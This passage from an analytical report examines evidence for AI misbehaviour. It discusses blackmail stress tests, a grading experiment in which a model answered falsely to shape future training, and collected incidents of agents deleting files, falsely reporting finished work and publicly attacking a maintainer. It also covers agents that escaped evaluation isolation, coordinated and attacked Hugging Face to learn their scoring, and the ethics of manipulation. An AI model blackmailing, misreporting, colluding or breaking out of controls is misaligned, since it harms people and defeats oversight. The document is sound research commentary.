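The published transcript could be the same, and equally alarming, in all three cases. This selection effect weakens the transcript as evidence, but researchers can avoid much of the problem by reporting how many scenarios they tried and how many produced misbehaviour. Among 2,000 scenarios, a bad model should misbehave in about 20 and a good one in about two. If the researchers report misbehaviour in exactly two, that count favours the good model over the bad one by about 700,000 to 1.

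Researchers keep the scenarios that work and revise them, as Anthropic did, so they find failures faster than they would by picking scenarios at random. Counting the versions they tried would therefore understate how thoroughly they had searched.

The problem is less serious for models that weren't the target of the search. Anthropic developed the blackmail scenario on two Claude models and didn't expect it to work so well on others, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed as often as Opus 4. A scenario that works on one company's model is probably more likely than a random one to work on another's. But high rates in models from five companies are hard to explain as a quirk of Claude, and they are the study's best evidence for a flaw common to many developers' training.

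In the 2026 work, Lynch and colleagues developed the fraud scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 altered records in only two of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so every time. Developing the scenario on Opus 4.5 should have made that model look worse, so that choice probably doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the main targets when they developed the scenario about the experiment, so its high score there is harder to interpret. The researchers propose a fixed set of scenarios that doesn't favour any developer.

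### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but researchers didn't work out how often such combinations would have turned up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

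Summerfield and his co-authors at Britain's AI Security Institute think anecdotes have misled people about AI in the same way. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him by posing as a blind person. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack adequate controls. A model told both to finish a task and to shut itself down may sometimes finish the task, and researchers may report that it resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and no one would be alarmed. Researchers could run both versions to find out whether the threat of shutdown makes any difference.

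Summerfield and his co-authors also object to descriptions of models that imply human beliefs and desires, such as Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone offstage.

The criticism of anecdotes applies well to the TaskRabbit story but less well to the blackmail study, which reported rates for 16 models and had a control condition. However, the study did not compare its contrived scenario with a more ordinary one, and Summerfield and colleagues are right that without this comparison it reveals little about how often models would misbehave in real use.

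One of the 2026 experiments better meets their demand for controls. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that records marked "no" would be used to discourage such behaviour in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4 per cent of 90 attempts. When the prompt said this about records marked "yes", it gave the wrong answer in 3.3 per cent. The records and the correct answer were the same both times, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference, whether or not the model has desires.

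An actor playing a gangster uses a fake gun, but an AI model with access to a company's email could send a real threat while playing a part. If a model harms people whenever its situation resembles a thriller, its developers need to fix that behavior, whatever causes it.

### What a stress test can establish

Researchers who defend the blackmail study say it was a stress test, meant to show what a model can do under pressure rather than what it usually does. Anthropic had trained Claude not to harm people, and nobody in the scenario asked it to. A single genuine case of blackmail, however long it took to find, therefore refutes the claim that this training works in every situation, just as one engineer who joined a cult refutes the claim that no intelligent person ever would.

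Summerfield and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. One bad call doesn't show whether the player cheated or made a mistake, so people need to see whether it happens again. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a single transcript. But Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, which can't be a random slip, although those runs all used the same very unusual scenario.

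They also reject the idea that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. They are right that how bad an outcome would be has no bearing on how likely it is, but it does affect which precautions are sensible. A 1 per cent chance of a fire may justify buying an alarm. Someone who thinks the blackmail study barely raises the probability of a disaster could still support requiring a person to approve an AI system's most dangerous actions.

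The defence succeeds only for the modest claim that training can fail. Someone who already believed that models would misbehave in some contrived situation learns little from one more example. She needs evidence about how often models misbehave outside such situations, which a stress test isn't designed to provide.

### Evidence from real use

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for misbehaviour in situations that no researcher had designed. They collected about 3.4 million posts on the social network X from October 2025 to March 2026 by searching for AI terms combined with words for deception or surprise. They kept posts that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. One AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for how strongly they suggested scheming or related behaviour. After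 merging posts about the same event, they had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

Most of these incidents were much less dramatic than blackmail. For example, some coding assistants deleted files against instructions or claimed to have done work they hadn't. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and none scored 9. The researchers describe most of the harm as minor or easy to reverse, though one assistant deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work.

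The only incident that scored 8 comes closest to the blackmail scenario. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used free software package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't explicitly tell it to behave this way. The maintainer described the incident himself, so this case doesn't depend on an anonymous screenshot. The incident makes it more plausible that a model could pressure a real person who stands in its way, although one case can't show how often this happens.

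Other cases are harder to assess because people can fake screenshots or leave out what they told the model to do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the scoring model to be sceptical, and on 52 sample posts it agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. This suggests the model read the posts much as people would, but it doesn't show that the posts were true. The definition of an incident is also broad, since it includes any misaligned action even if the model hid nothing. In one case, an assistant misunderstood an instruction to clear some temporary files and erased a whole drive, which did serious damage but looks like an ordinary mistake.

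Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so growing public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But more people may have started using AI agents that can act on their own. A fivefold increase in use would produce about a fivefold increase in incidents even if each agent was no more likely to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use or better reporting could account for the rise.

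These incidents also come from a search, since users post the conversations that surprise them and the researchers looked for signs of surprise. Nobody knows how many uneventful conversations there were for each of the 698. But the users were mostly trying to get work done, not to make a model misbehave, so the collection, unlike the blackmail study, can support conclusions about real use, mainly about ignored instructions and false reports of finished work. The collection ends in March 2026, before that summer's more serious incidents. To estimate how often models misbehave, researchers would need a random sample of all conversations, including those that users didn't post.

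## Whether AI demonstrations and incidents have changed minds

In 2024, a researcher who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity tried to explain why demonstrations often fail to persuade people who know how AI works. He imagined an optimist watching a system misbehave. Nobody gets hurt, and the system does nothing she couldn't have predicted from its code and training, so she sees no reason to change her mind.

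Her reasoning is sound if she would have predicted the behaviour whether or not AI was dangerous. But as the researcher pointed out, almost any behaviour looks predictable afterwards. Anthropic didn't expect its blackmail scenario to work so well on other companies' models, so an optimist who says the result was obvious is claiming to have known more than the people who ran the test. She could support this claim by writing down her predictions before the next test.

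### Different doubts need different evidence

The researcher mainly argued that people doubt the danger for different reasons. He thought some were wrong about how algorithms behave, others were wrong about how people or institutions behave, and many had never connected the relevant facts. A demonstration that a model will blackmail someone may surprise a person in the first group, but it won't persuade someone who already expects models to misbehave and trusts companies to keep dangerous ones switched off. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, similarly separates the two sides' factual premises from their causal, moral and definitional ones.

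Readers replied that a strong enough demonstration would change minds. One imagined travelling back in time with a handgun and meeting a man who understands the chemistry of gunpowder but laughs at the idea that a small lump of metal could hurt him from a distance. Shooting an apple out of his hand would change his mind. The researcher agreed that some demonstrations would persuade some people. But he thought only a real disaster could disprove the belief that nobody would ever run an AI that kills people, or that a government would step in.

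Shooting an apple with the gun is persuasive because it is a harmless version of shooting a person. Researchers can similarly show that a model will deceive its user, but there is no obvious harmless version of an AI takeover of the world. Another reader made much the same point and concluded that demonstrations could persuade people who doubt that AI will be powerful or misaligned, but not people who doubt that it could escape human control.

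A sceptic who joined the discussion accepted the imagined optimist as a fair sketch of his position. He named results that would change his mind, such as a system trained only to predict text starting to pursue some goal single-mindedly. He was unmoved when researchers gave a system a goal and then watched it pursue that goal. He objected that these demonstrations tested something he had never denied.

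### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the study. The worried group were experts whom the study's funder and the effective altruism community had recommended. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

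Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The debate accounted for little of even this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

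Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also agreed more than one might expect. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

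The Institute traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. The two groups differed over what counts as a good reason, so their dispute has some features of a deep disagreement.

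The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. One of the best test questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer should shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

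An example in the Institute's summary shows why the effect is so small. A sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks some warning sign has a 20 per cent chance of appearing. If it appears, her estimate rises to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.41 per cent. The weighted average is 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41, or about 1 per cent. It has to equal her present estimate, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. For the same reason, anyone who thinks the warning sign should raise her estimate must accept that its absence should lower it. Even if the sign appears, her estimate more than triples but remains far below 20 per cent.

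Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. This can be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind may have found new evidence. But if everyone waits for everyone else, a group may respond slowly to evidence that each member would otherwise have taken seriously.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its result isn't very unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. The Institute had also picked people because they disagreed strongly, so they were less likely to converge than two people chosen at random.

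According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to an earlier Institute project found that experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to test results that AI systems then achieved. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by June 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. This suggests that superforecasters now expect powerful AI about as soon as experts do, but a sceptic who expects people to keep AI under control can accept an earlier date without thinking a catastrophe much more likely.

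### Talks and short messages

Newcomers may be easier to persuade than people with settled views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35 and raised some counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. The researchers could match answers from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

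Before the event, the median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad was about 50 per cent, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Afterwards it was about 70 per cent. Because people chose from seven ranges, the change in the median exaggerates the shift. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61 per cent of people didn't change their answer.

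| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move upwards at the observed rate as they would be if movement in either direction was equally likely. The imbalance between the 29 people who went up and the six who went down was therefore probably not a fluke, but the calculation doesn't show why they moved. They may have been persuaded by a good argument or wanted to agree with the speaker. There was no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical. The pattern in the table fits the claim that informed people are harder to move, though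 the experts may have already heard the arguments.

Noah Wilson ran a smaller pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk, and 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned. This is weak evidence. Wilson asked people whether the text had affected them, so they could guess what he hoped to hear, and 20 of them were his friends and family. The differences between the four texts' results could easily have been due to chance.

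*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. On each of 15 screens, people saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. This method only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages could come last even if people found them fairly persuasive.

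Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* proposed experiments of this kind in Britain and the United States. In the British trial, whose results appeared in March 2026, 3,467 adults read about various harms from AI. On the index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Yet in experiments with 10,800 people in the two countries, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, without making them less concerned about immediate harms. A message can therefore change what people believe but do little to make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction with their own lives, though they admit they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI.

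There is less evidence about officials. Supporters of ControlAI, a campaign group, credit it with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Their public backing shows that these politicians are willing to take a position, but not that the campaign changed their minds. To establish that, one would need to know how many already agreed, how many refused, and what similar politicians did without a visit from ControlAI.

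### What polls can show about the public

A reported fall in public concern about losing control of AI, from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, is not a safe basis for any conclusion. Campaigners who want less talk of extinction sometimes attribute the finding to the Seismic Foundation and say the fall happened despite all the warnings. Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, but the fieldwork took place only in June 2025, so it couldn't have shown a fall without an earlier poll for comparison. In November 2025, Trippenbach, who works for Seismic, and his colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60 per cent.

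Comparing different polls is risky because the wording matters so much. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, 85 per cent of Americans said in the summer of 2025 that they were concerned about this, or 58 per cent excluding those who were only "somewhat" concerned. An overlapping survey, described in Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025), put concern about AI in general at 33 per cent. The surveys were so close in time that the difference can't plausibly be explained by a change in opinion.

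Polls that repeat a question are more useful, and they point to a gradual rise in concern. The survey Axios reported had found 30 per cent a year earlier. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025 and found that worry had grown since 2023, although most people still worried only a little. Pew Research Center (2025) found Americans much more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2026, Gallup found that 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent the year before. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 per cent. None of these polls shows what caused the change, and people who fear for their jobs may give the same answers as people who fear extinction.

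### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scoring the agents.

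The imagined optimist could still give her old answer, since nobody died and OpenAI had set the agents to work on hacking. But the attack also bears on doubts about institutions, which a test of a model's behaviour can't address. Anyone who assumed that developers would keep such tests sealed off, or would notice at once if an agent got out, had good reason to reconsider. So did anyone who had predicted that no leading company would ever slow down, because OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

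The timing suggests that the attack contributed to these pauses, but it wasn't the only possible cause. On 7 August, OpenAI had also said it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "critical" level of danger, and had stopped some work that didn't meet tighter controls. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. Anthropic also halted some evaluations and training for several weeks, after disclosing that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies changed what they did, at least for a while, but they may not have changed their estimates of the chance of extinction.

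On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. Anthropic had already argued in June, before the attack, that the world should have the option of slowing down, so this was not a conversion. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match his commitment on evaluators. It is unclear from Altman's statement alone whether he was responding to the attack, to a rival's public promise or to growing pressure from politicians.

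Others changed their positions less. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump rejected guardrails on AI in mid-September. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

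Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, and that order of events could easily have led a reader to think the attack had prompted it.

Even a company's immediate reason for acting can be unclear. In late September, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. If that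 report is right, the link between evidence and decision is clearer here than in the other cases. The people persuaded had run the tests themselves and could examine everything the model did, which outside sceptics usually can't.

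## When a vivid demonstration is manipulation

A legislator who hears about a test of an AI system usually sees only what someone else chooses to show him. That person may show him an alarming transcript without explaining how researchers produced it. Whether she has manipulated him is a separate question from whether the transcript is good evidence, since people can mislead with strong evidence or present weak evidence honestly. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their theories have the most difficulty with cases where the two people start from different frameworks.

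### Four theories of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces manipulation with the example of Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's plans by giving her reasons and doesn't want to use force. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

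Perhaps they all bypass or subvert Tonya's reason. Gorin (2014) says in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that this is the dominant view of manipulation among philosophers, if there is one. The clearest case would be an advertisement that flashed past too quickly to notice and still made people buy a drink. Such advertisements probably don't work, but if they did, they would change what people do without giving them anything to think about.

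Tonya can think about Irving's nagging and decide whether to give in, so on a strict reading of the theory he hasn't bypassed her reason. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which covers too much. A road-safety campaign doesn't obviously manipulate drivers by showing them a photograph of a crash, even though the photograph may tell them nothing new about the dangers of texting at the wheel. Defenders of the theory can reply that some appeals to feeling are rational, but then they have to say which ones, and that is close to the question they were trying to answer.

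*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how a person makes decisions, and the person isn't conscious of this and couldn't easily discover it. For example, a cafeteria manager may put healthy food at eye level because customers tend to take what they see first. Susser and colleagues think this is plausibly manipulative, though it may be justified. They don't think nutrition labels are manipulative, because labels encourage people to stop and think.

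Some manipulators don't hide what they are doing. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, but her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice clearly sees what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels.

Susser and colleagues suspect that people like Mike are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. They add that once someone knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other. But knowing about an influence doesn't always enable people to resist it, as another of Klenk's examples illustrates. Zaire works in online marketing and hasn't planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how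 and why companies target people like her, and she tries to ignore the advertisements, but she still starts to doubt her plans.

The philosopher Robert Noggle sees manipulation as a kind of trickery. In a 1996 paper, he defined it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards they ought to meet. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A person's attention falls short if he dwells on something that matters less to his decision. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago makes Othello believe that his faithful wife is betraying him and feel unjustified jealousy.

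In Noggle's account, the ideals are the influencer's. Iago knows Othello's jealousy is unjustified. If he had sincerely believed that Othello's wife was unfaithful, he would have been wrong, but telling Othello wouldn't have been manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant account of its type.

Mike is also a problem for Noggle. He thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents, so he isn't trying to give her an emotion he considers inappropriate. By Noggle's test he isn't manipulating her, though he seems to be. The philosopher Jason Hanna would use objective standards instead, and ask whether her guilt really is excessive. But this would count some honest people as manipulators. When doctors still blamed stomach ulcers on stress, a doctor might have frightened a patient into giving up a demanding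 job. It would be odd to call him a manipulator because the best medical opinion of his day was wrong. *Interpersonal Manipulation* credits Noggle with powerful arguments against Hanna's alternative.

Nagging is also hard to describe as trickery, because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times isn't trying to make his parents believe anything false. Noggle has more recently suggested that this kind of pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment, which is a mistake even if none of their beliefs is false.

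Gorin and Klenk look instead at how the influencer chooses her methods. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, retells Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. She doesn't care whether the arguments are true. Klenk thinks she is acting manipulatively, even though she hasn't bypassed the voters' reason or played on their emotions.

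Klenk defines manipulation as choosing a method to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. One test is whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons at all. Klenk applies the idea to software too. A system that recommends videos to keep people watching isn't designed to show them why a video is worth their time.

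An obvious objection is that this counts nearly everyone as a manipulator. A father who gets his toddler into a coat by pretending it is a race isn't trying to show the child reasons to wear one. Klenk accepts that many parents and sellers act manipulatively in his sense, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This reply is consistent, but it makes the accusation much weaker, because anyone who calls a demonstration manipulative in Klenk's sense still has to show that there is something wrong with it.

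It is also hard to see how the politician has manipulated her voters if they vote for her because of her arguments and those arguments happen to be sound. Klenk's definition covers only acting manipulatively, and he thinks being manipulated needs a separate theory.

### What bedrock does to these theories

A persuader at bedrock has no argument left that the other person must accept, so whatever she does next will be something other than argument. On the looser version of the bypassing theory, this settles the matter against her:

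1. Any influence other than argument bypasses reason.
2. Any influence that bypasses reason is manipulation.
3. A convert could not have reasoned his way to his new judgments from his old framework, so anyone who brought about his conversion used something other than argument.
4. Therefore anyone who brings about a conversion manipulates the convert.

If this were right, Moore would manipulate the king by walking him through the ruins, and Wisdom's tutor would have manipulated the boy by writing out a series of sums. If Franken is right that children learn to give and accept reasons through training, then everyone who can reason would have gained that ability through manipulation. The accusation would apply to every teacher, so it would be no use for criticising any of them. The best response is to reject the first step, since people can think carefully about what someone shows them and dismiss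 it if they find it mistaken.

The strict version has the opposite fault. If manipulation must bypass reason completely, almost no conversion to a new framework counts as manipulation, because most converts think hard about what is happening to them, even those a preacher has terrified.

The hidden-influence theory does better, because it distinguishes a missionary who says why he has come from a man who invites a lonely neighbour to join a choir and never mentions that he hopes to convert him. But even an open missionary can't make his hearers understand beforehand how a new way of life will change them. If that ignorance made his influence hidden, all conversion would be manipulation again, so the theory should cover only what persuaders conceal. Openness also gives people limited protection, since a preacher could announce that he means to work on his hearers' guilt until they give in,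 and then do it.

Noggle's test has a more controversial result. Suppose a missionary tells people that they are sinners and hopes they will feel guilty and afraid. He sincerely believes that they are sinners and that guilt and fear are the right response, so by Noggle's test he isn't manipulating them. Someone who thinks of manipulation as a kind of bad faith can count this in the test's favour. The missionary is trying to share what he takes to be the truth, and the test would still count a fraud who preached the same sermon for money as a manipulator.

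Someone who cares more about the hearers can object that the test depends on what the preacher believes, even though they feel the same fear whether he is sincere or a fraud. The test also excuses a missionary more readily the more fanatical he is, because a fanatic will think almost any degree of terror is fitting.

Hanna's objective standards are less useful here than in Janice's case. An atheist will say that nobody should feel guilty before God, because there is no God, and a believer will say that everyone should. They would have to settle their dispute about religion before they could determine whether the missionary's listeners feel more guilt than they should. The atheist may well be right, but if she calls the missionary a manipulator on this ground, she is only repeating that his religion is false, which he has no more reason to accept than before.

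Klenk's question is easier for people with different frameworks to investigate together, because it concerns how the missionary chooses his methods. Suppose he learns that his all-night services make people equally devoted to whatever doctrine the preacher teaches. If he wants to show people reasons, this should trouble him, and he might tell them to go home and sleep before they commit. If he carries on because the services fill the church, he is indifferent to whether people see reasons. A believer and an atheist could agree about which description fits him. We can't identify every bad method this way, since a missionary who cares about reasons but wrongly thinks that exhausted people see them more clearly would be a bad teacher rather than a manipulator.

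### One transcript shown in four ways

Suppose a campaigner wants a legislator to support a bill that would require a person to approve an AI agent's riskiest actions. She sincerely believes that misaligned AI is a serious danger. She has a genuine transcript from a test in which a model threatens to expose an executive's affair, and she could present it in any of four ways:

- **Full briefing:** She shows the transcript and explains how often each model did this, how the researchers searched for the scenario, and that they knew of no such case in real use.
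- **Bare transcript:** She shows the transcript and says nothing else about it. She chose it because it gets a strong reaction, and she hasn't asked herself what it proves.
- **Expected misreading:** She does the same, but an aide has told her that this legislator will think it happened during ordinary work at a real company.
- **Invented details:** She adds that the company was real and that the executive had to resign.

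The table shows whether she manipulates him according to each theory, using the strict version of the first.

| Presentation | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Trickery (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full briefing | No | No | No | No |
| Bare transcript | No | No | No | Yes |
| Expected misreading | No | Yes, if she is relying on his mistake | Yes, if she wants him to make it | Yes |
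| Invented details | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither version of the bypassing theory separates an honest briefing from a fraudulent one. Under the strict version, the lie would not count as manipulation, because the legislator may reason well from the falsehoods she told him. All four presentations would count under the looser version, since the threatening message works on his feelings each time.

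The full briefing passes the last test only if she gives the figures so that he can judge for himself. If she includes them only because he trusts people who quote figures, she is in the same position as Gorin's politician. Either way, he has everything he needs to assess the evidence, so he should care more about what she tells him than about why.

The theories disagree most sharply about the case where she shows him only the transcript. She would have shown him anything that got the same reaction, whether or not it told him something about the danger, but she isn't deliberately hiding how the researchers found it or trying to make him believe anything she thinks is false. If she had decided, after thinking about it, that he most needed to see one genuine case, she would no longer be indifferent to whether it informed him. But he would be no better informed, and she could still be at fault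 for telling him too little.

If she expects him to misread the demonstration, it matters whether she wants the mistake or only foresees it. If she is counting on it, she is exploiting a weakness he doesn't know about and trying to give him a belief she knows is false. That fails Noggle's test even if she thinks he will end up about as worried as he should be, because the false belief is enough to fail it. She can mislead him without saying anything untrue, as Pasteur did by keeping quiet about how he had made his vaccine. If she foresees the mistake and regrets it, she isn't trying to trick him, though it is hard to believe she regrets it much when she could correct it in one sentence.

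Manipulation may still be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. Few philosophers would say that he acts wrongly, all things considered. The campaigner also believes that many lives are at stake, but the interrogator has no better way to find the bomb, while she could give the full briefing in a few extra minutes. If she expects the full briefing to leave the legislator unmoved, she should consider whether the evidence is weaker than she thought.

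### What the blackmail exercise was for

In February 2026, Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported in The New Yorker that a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team had told him the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers. The researcher wanted results that were "visceral enough to land with people" and that would make the risk salient to those "who had never thought about it before" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

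This is one unnamed person's account, and others at the company have described the purpose differently. Anthropic wrote in the study that it was looking for early warning of risks so that researchers could develop safeguards. Another researcher defended the experiment as proof that safety training can fail. The same experiment can serve all these purposes, but the remark shows that at least one person on the team valued the result partly for its emotional effect.

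The first defence is that vivid evidence can correct a mistake. A driver who texts despite knowing that it kills people has the information, but her fear is weaker than the danger warrants. A campaign that shows her a photograph of a crash may bring her fear closer to the right level. In Noggle's terms, the campaign is helping her emotions meet the ideal, which is the opposite of manipulating her. If policymakers were ignoring a serious danger from AI, a memorable story could do the same for them.

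The comparison with road safety is only partly convincing. Researchers have counted crashes, so people can check whether the fear a photograph produces is in proportion to the danger. Nobody knows how often AI models would blackmail people in real use, and the blackmail rates come from a scenario that researchers had searched for. Policymakers who had never thought about the risk also had no earlier estimate to correct. For them the story would serve as both a reminder of the risk and the evidence for it, and it is much better as a reminder. The defence works best if the story leads them to ask how common such behaviour is, rather than to treat the story as the answer.

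The second defence is that Anthropic published the caveats. It stated near the start of the study that everything happened in simulations with fictional people and companies, and it mentioned in the summary that there were no known cases in real use. Anthropic also gave a scientific reason for closing off the model's other options. If every model faces the same choice between blackmail and failure, researchers can compare how often each one misbehaves in the same way. It released its code so that other people could repeat the work. Someone who wanted to keep an audience from checking the evidence would be unlikely to do all this.

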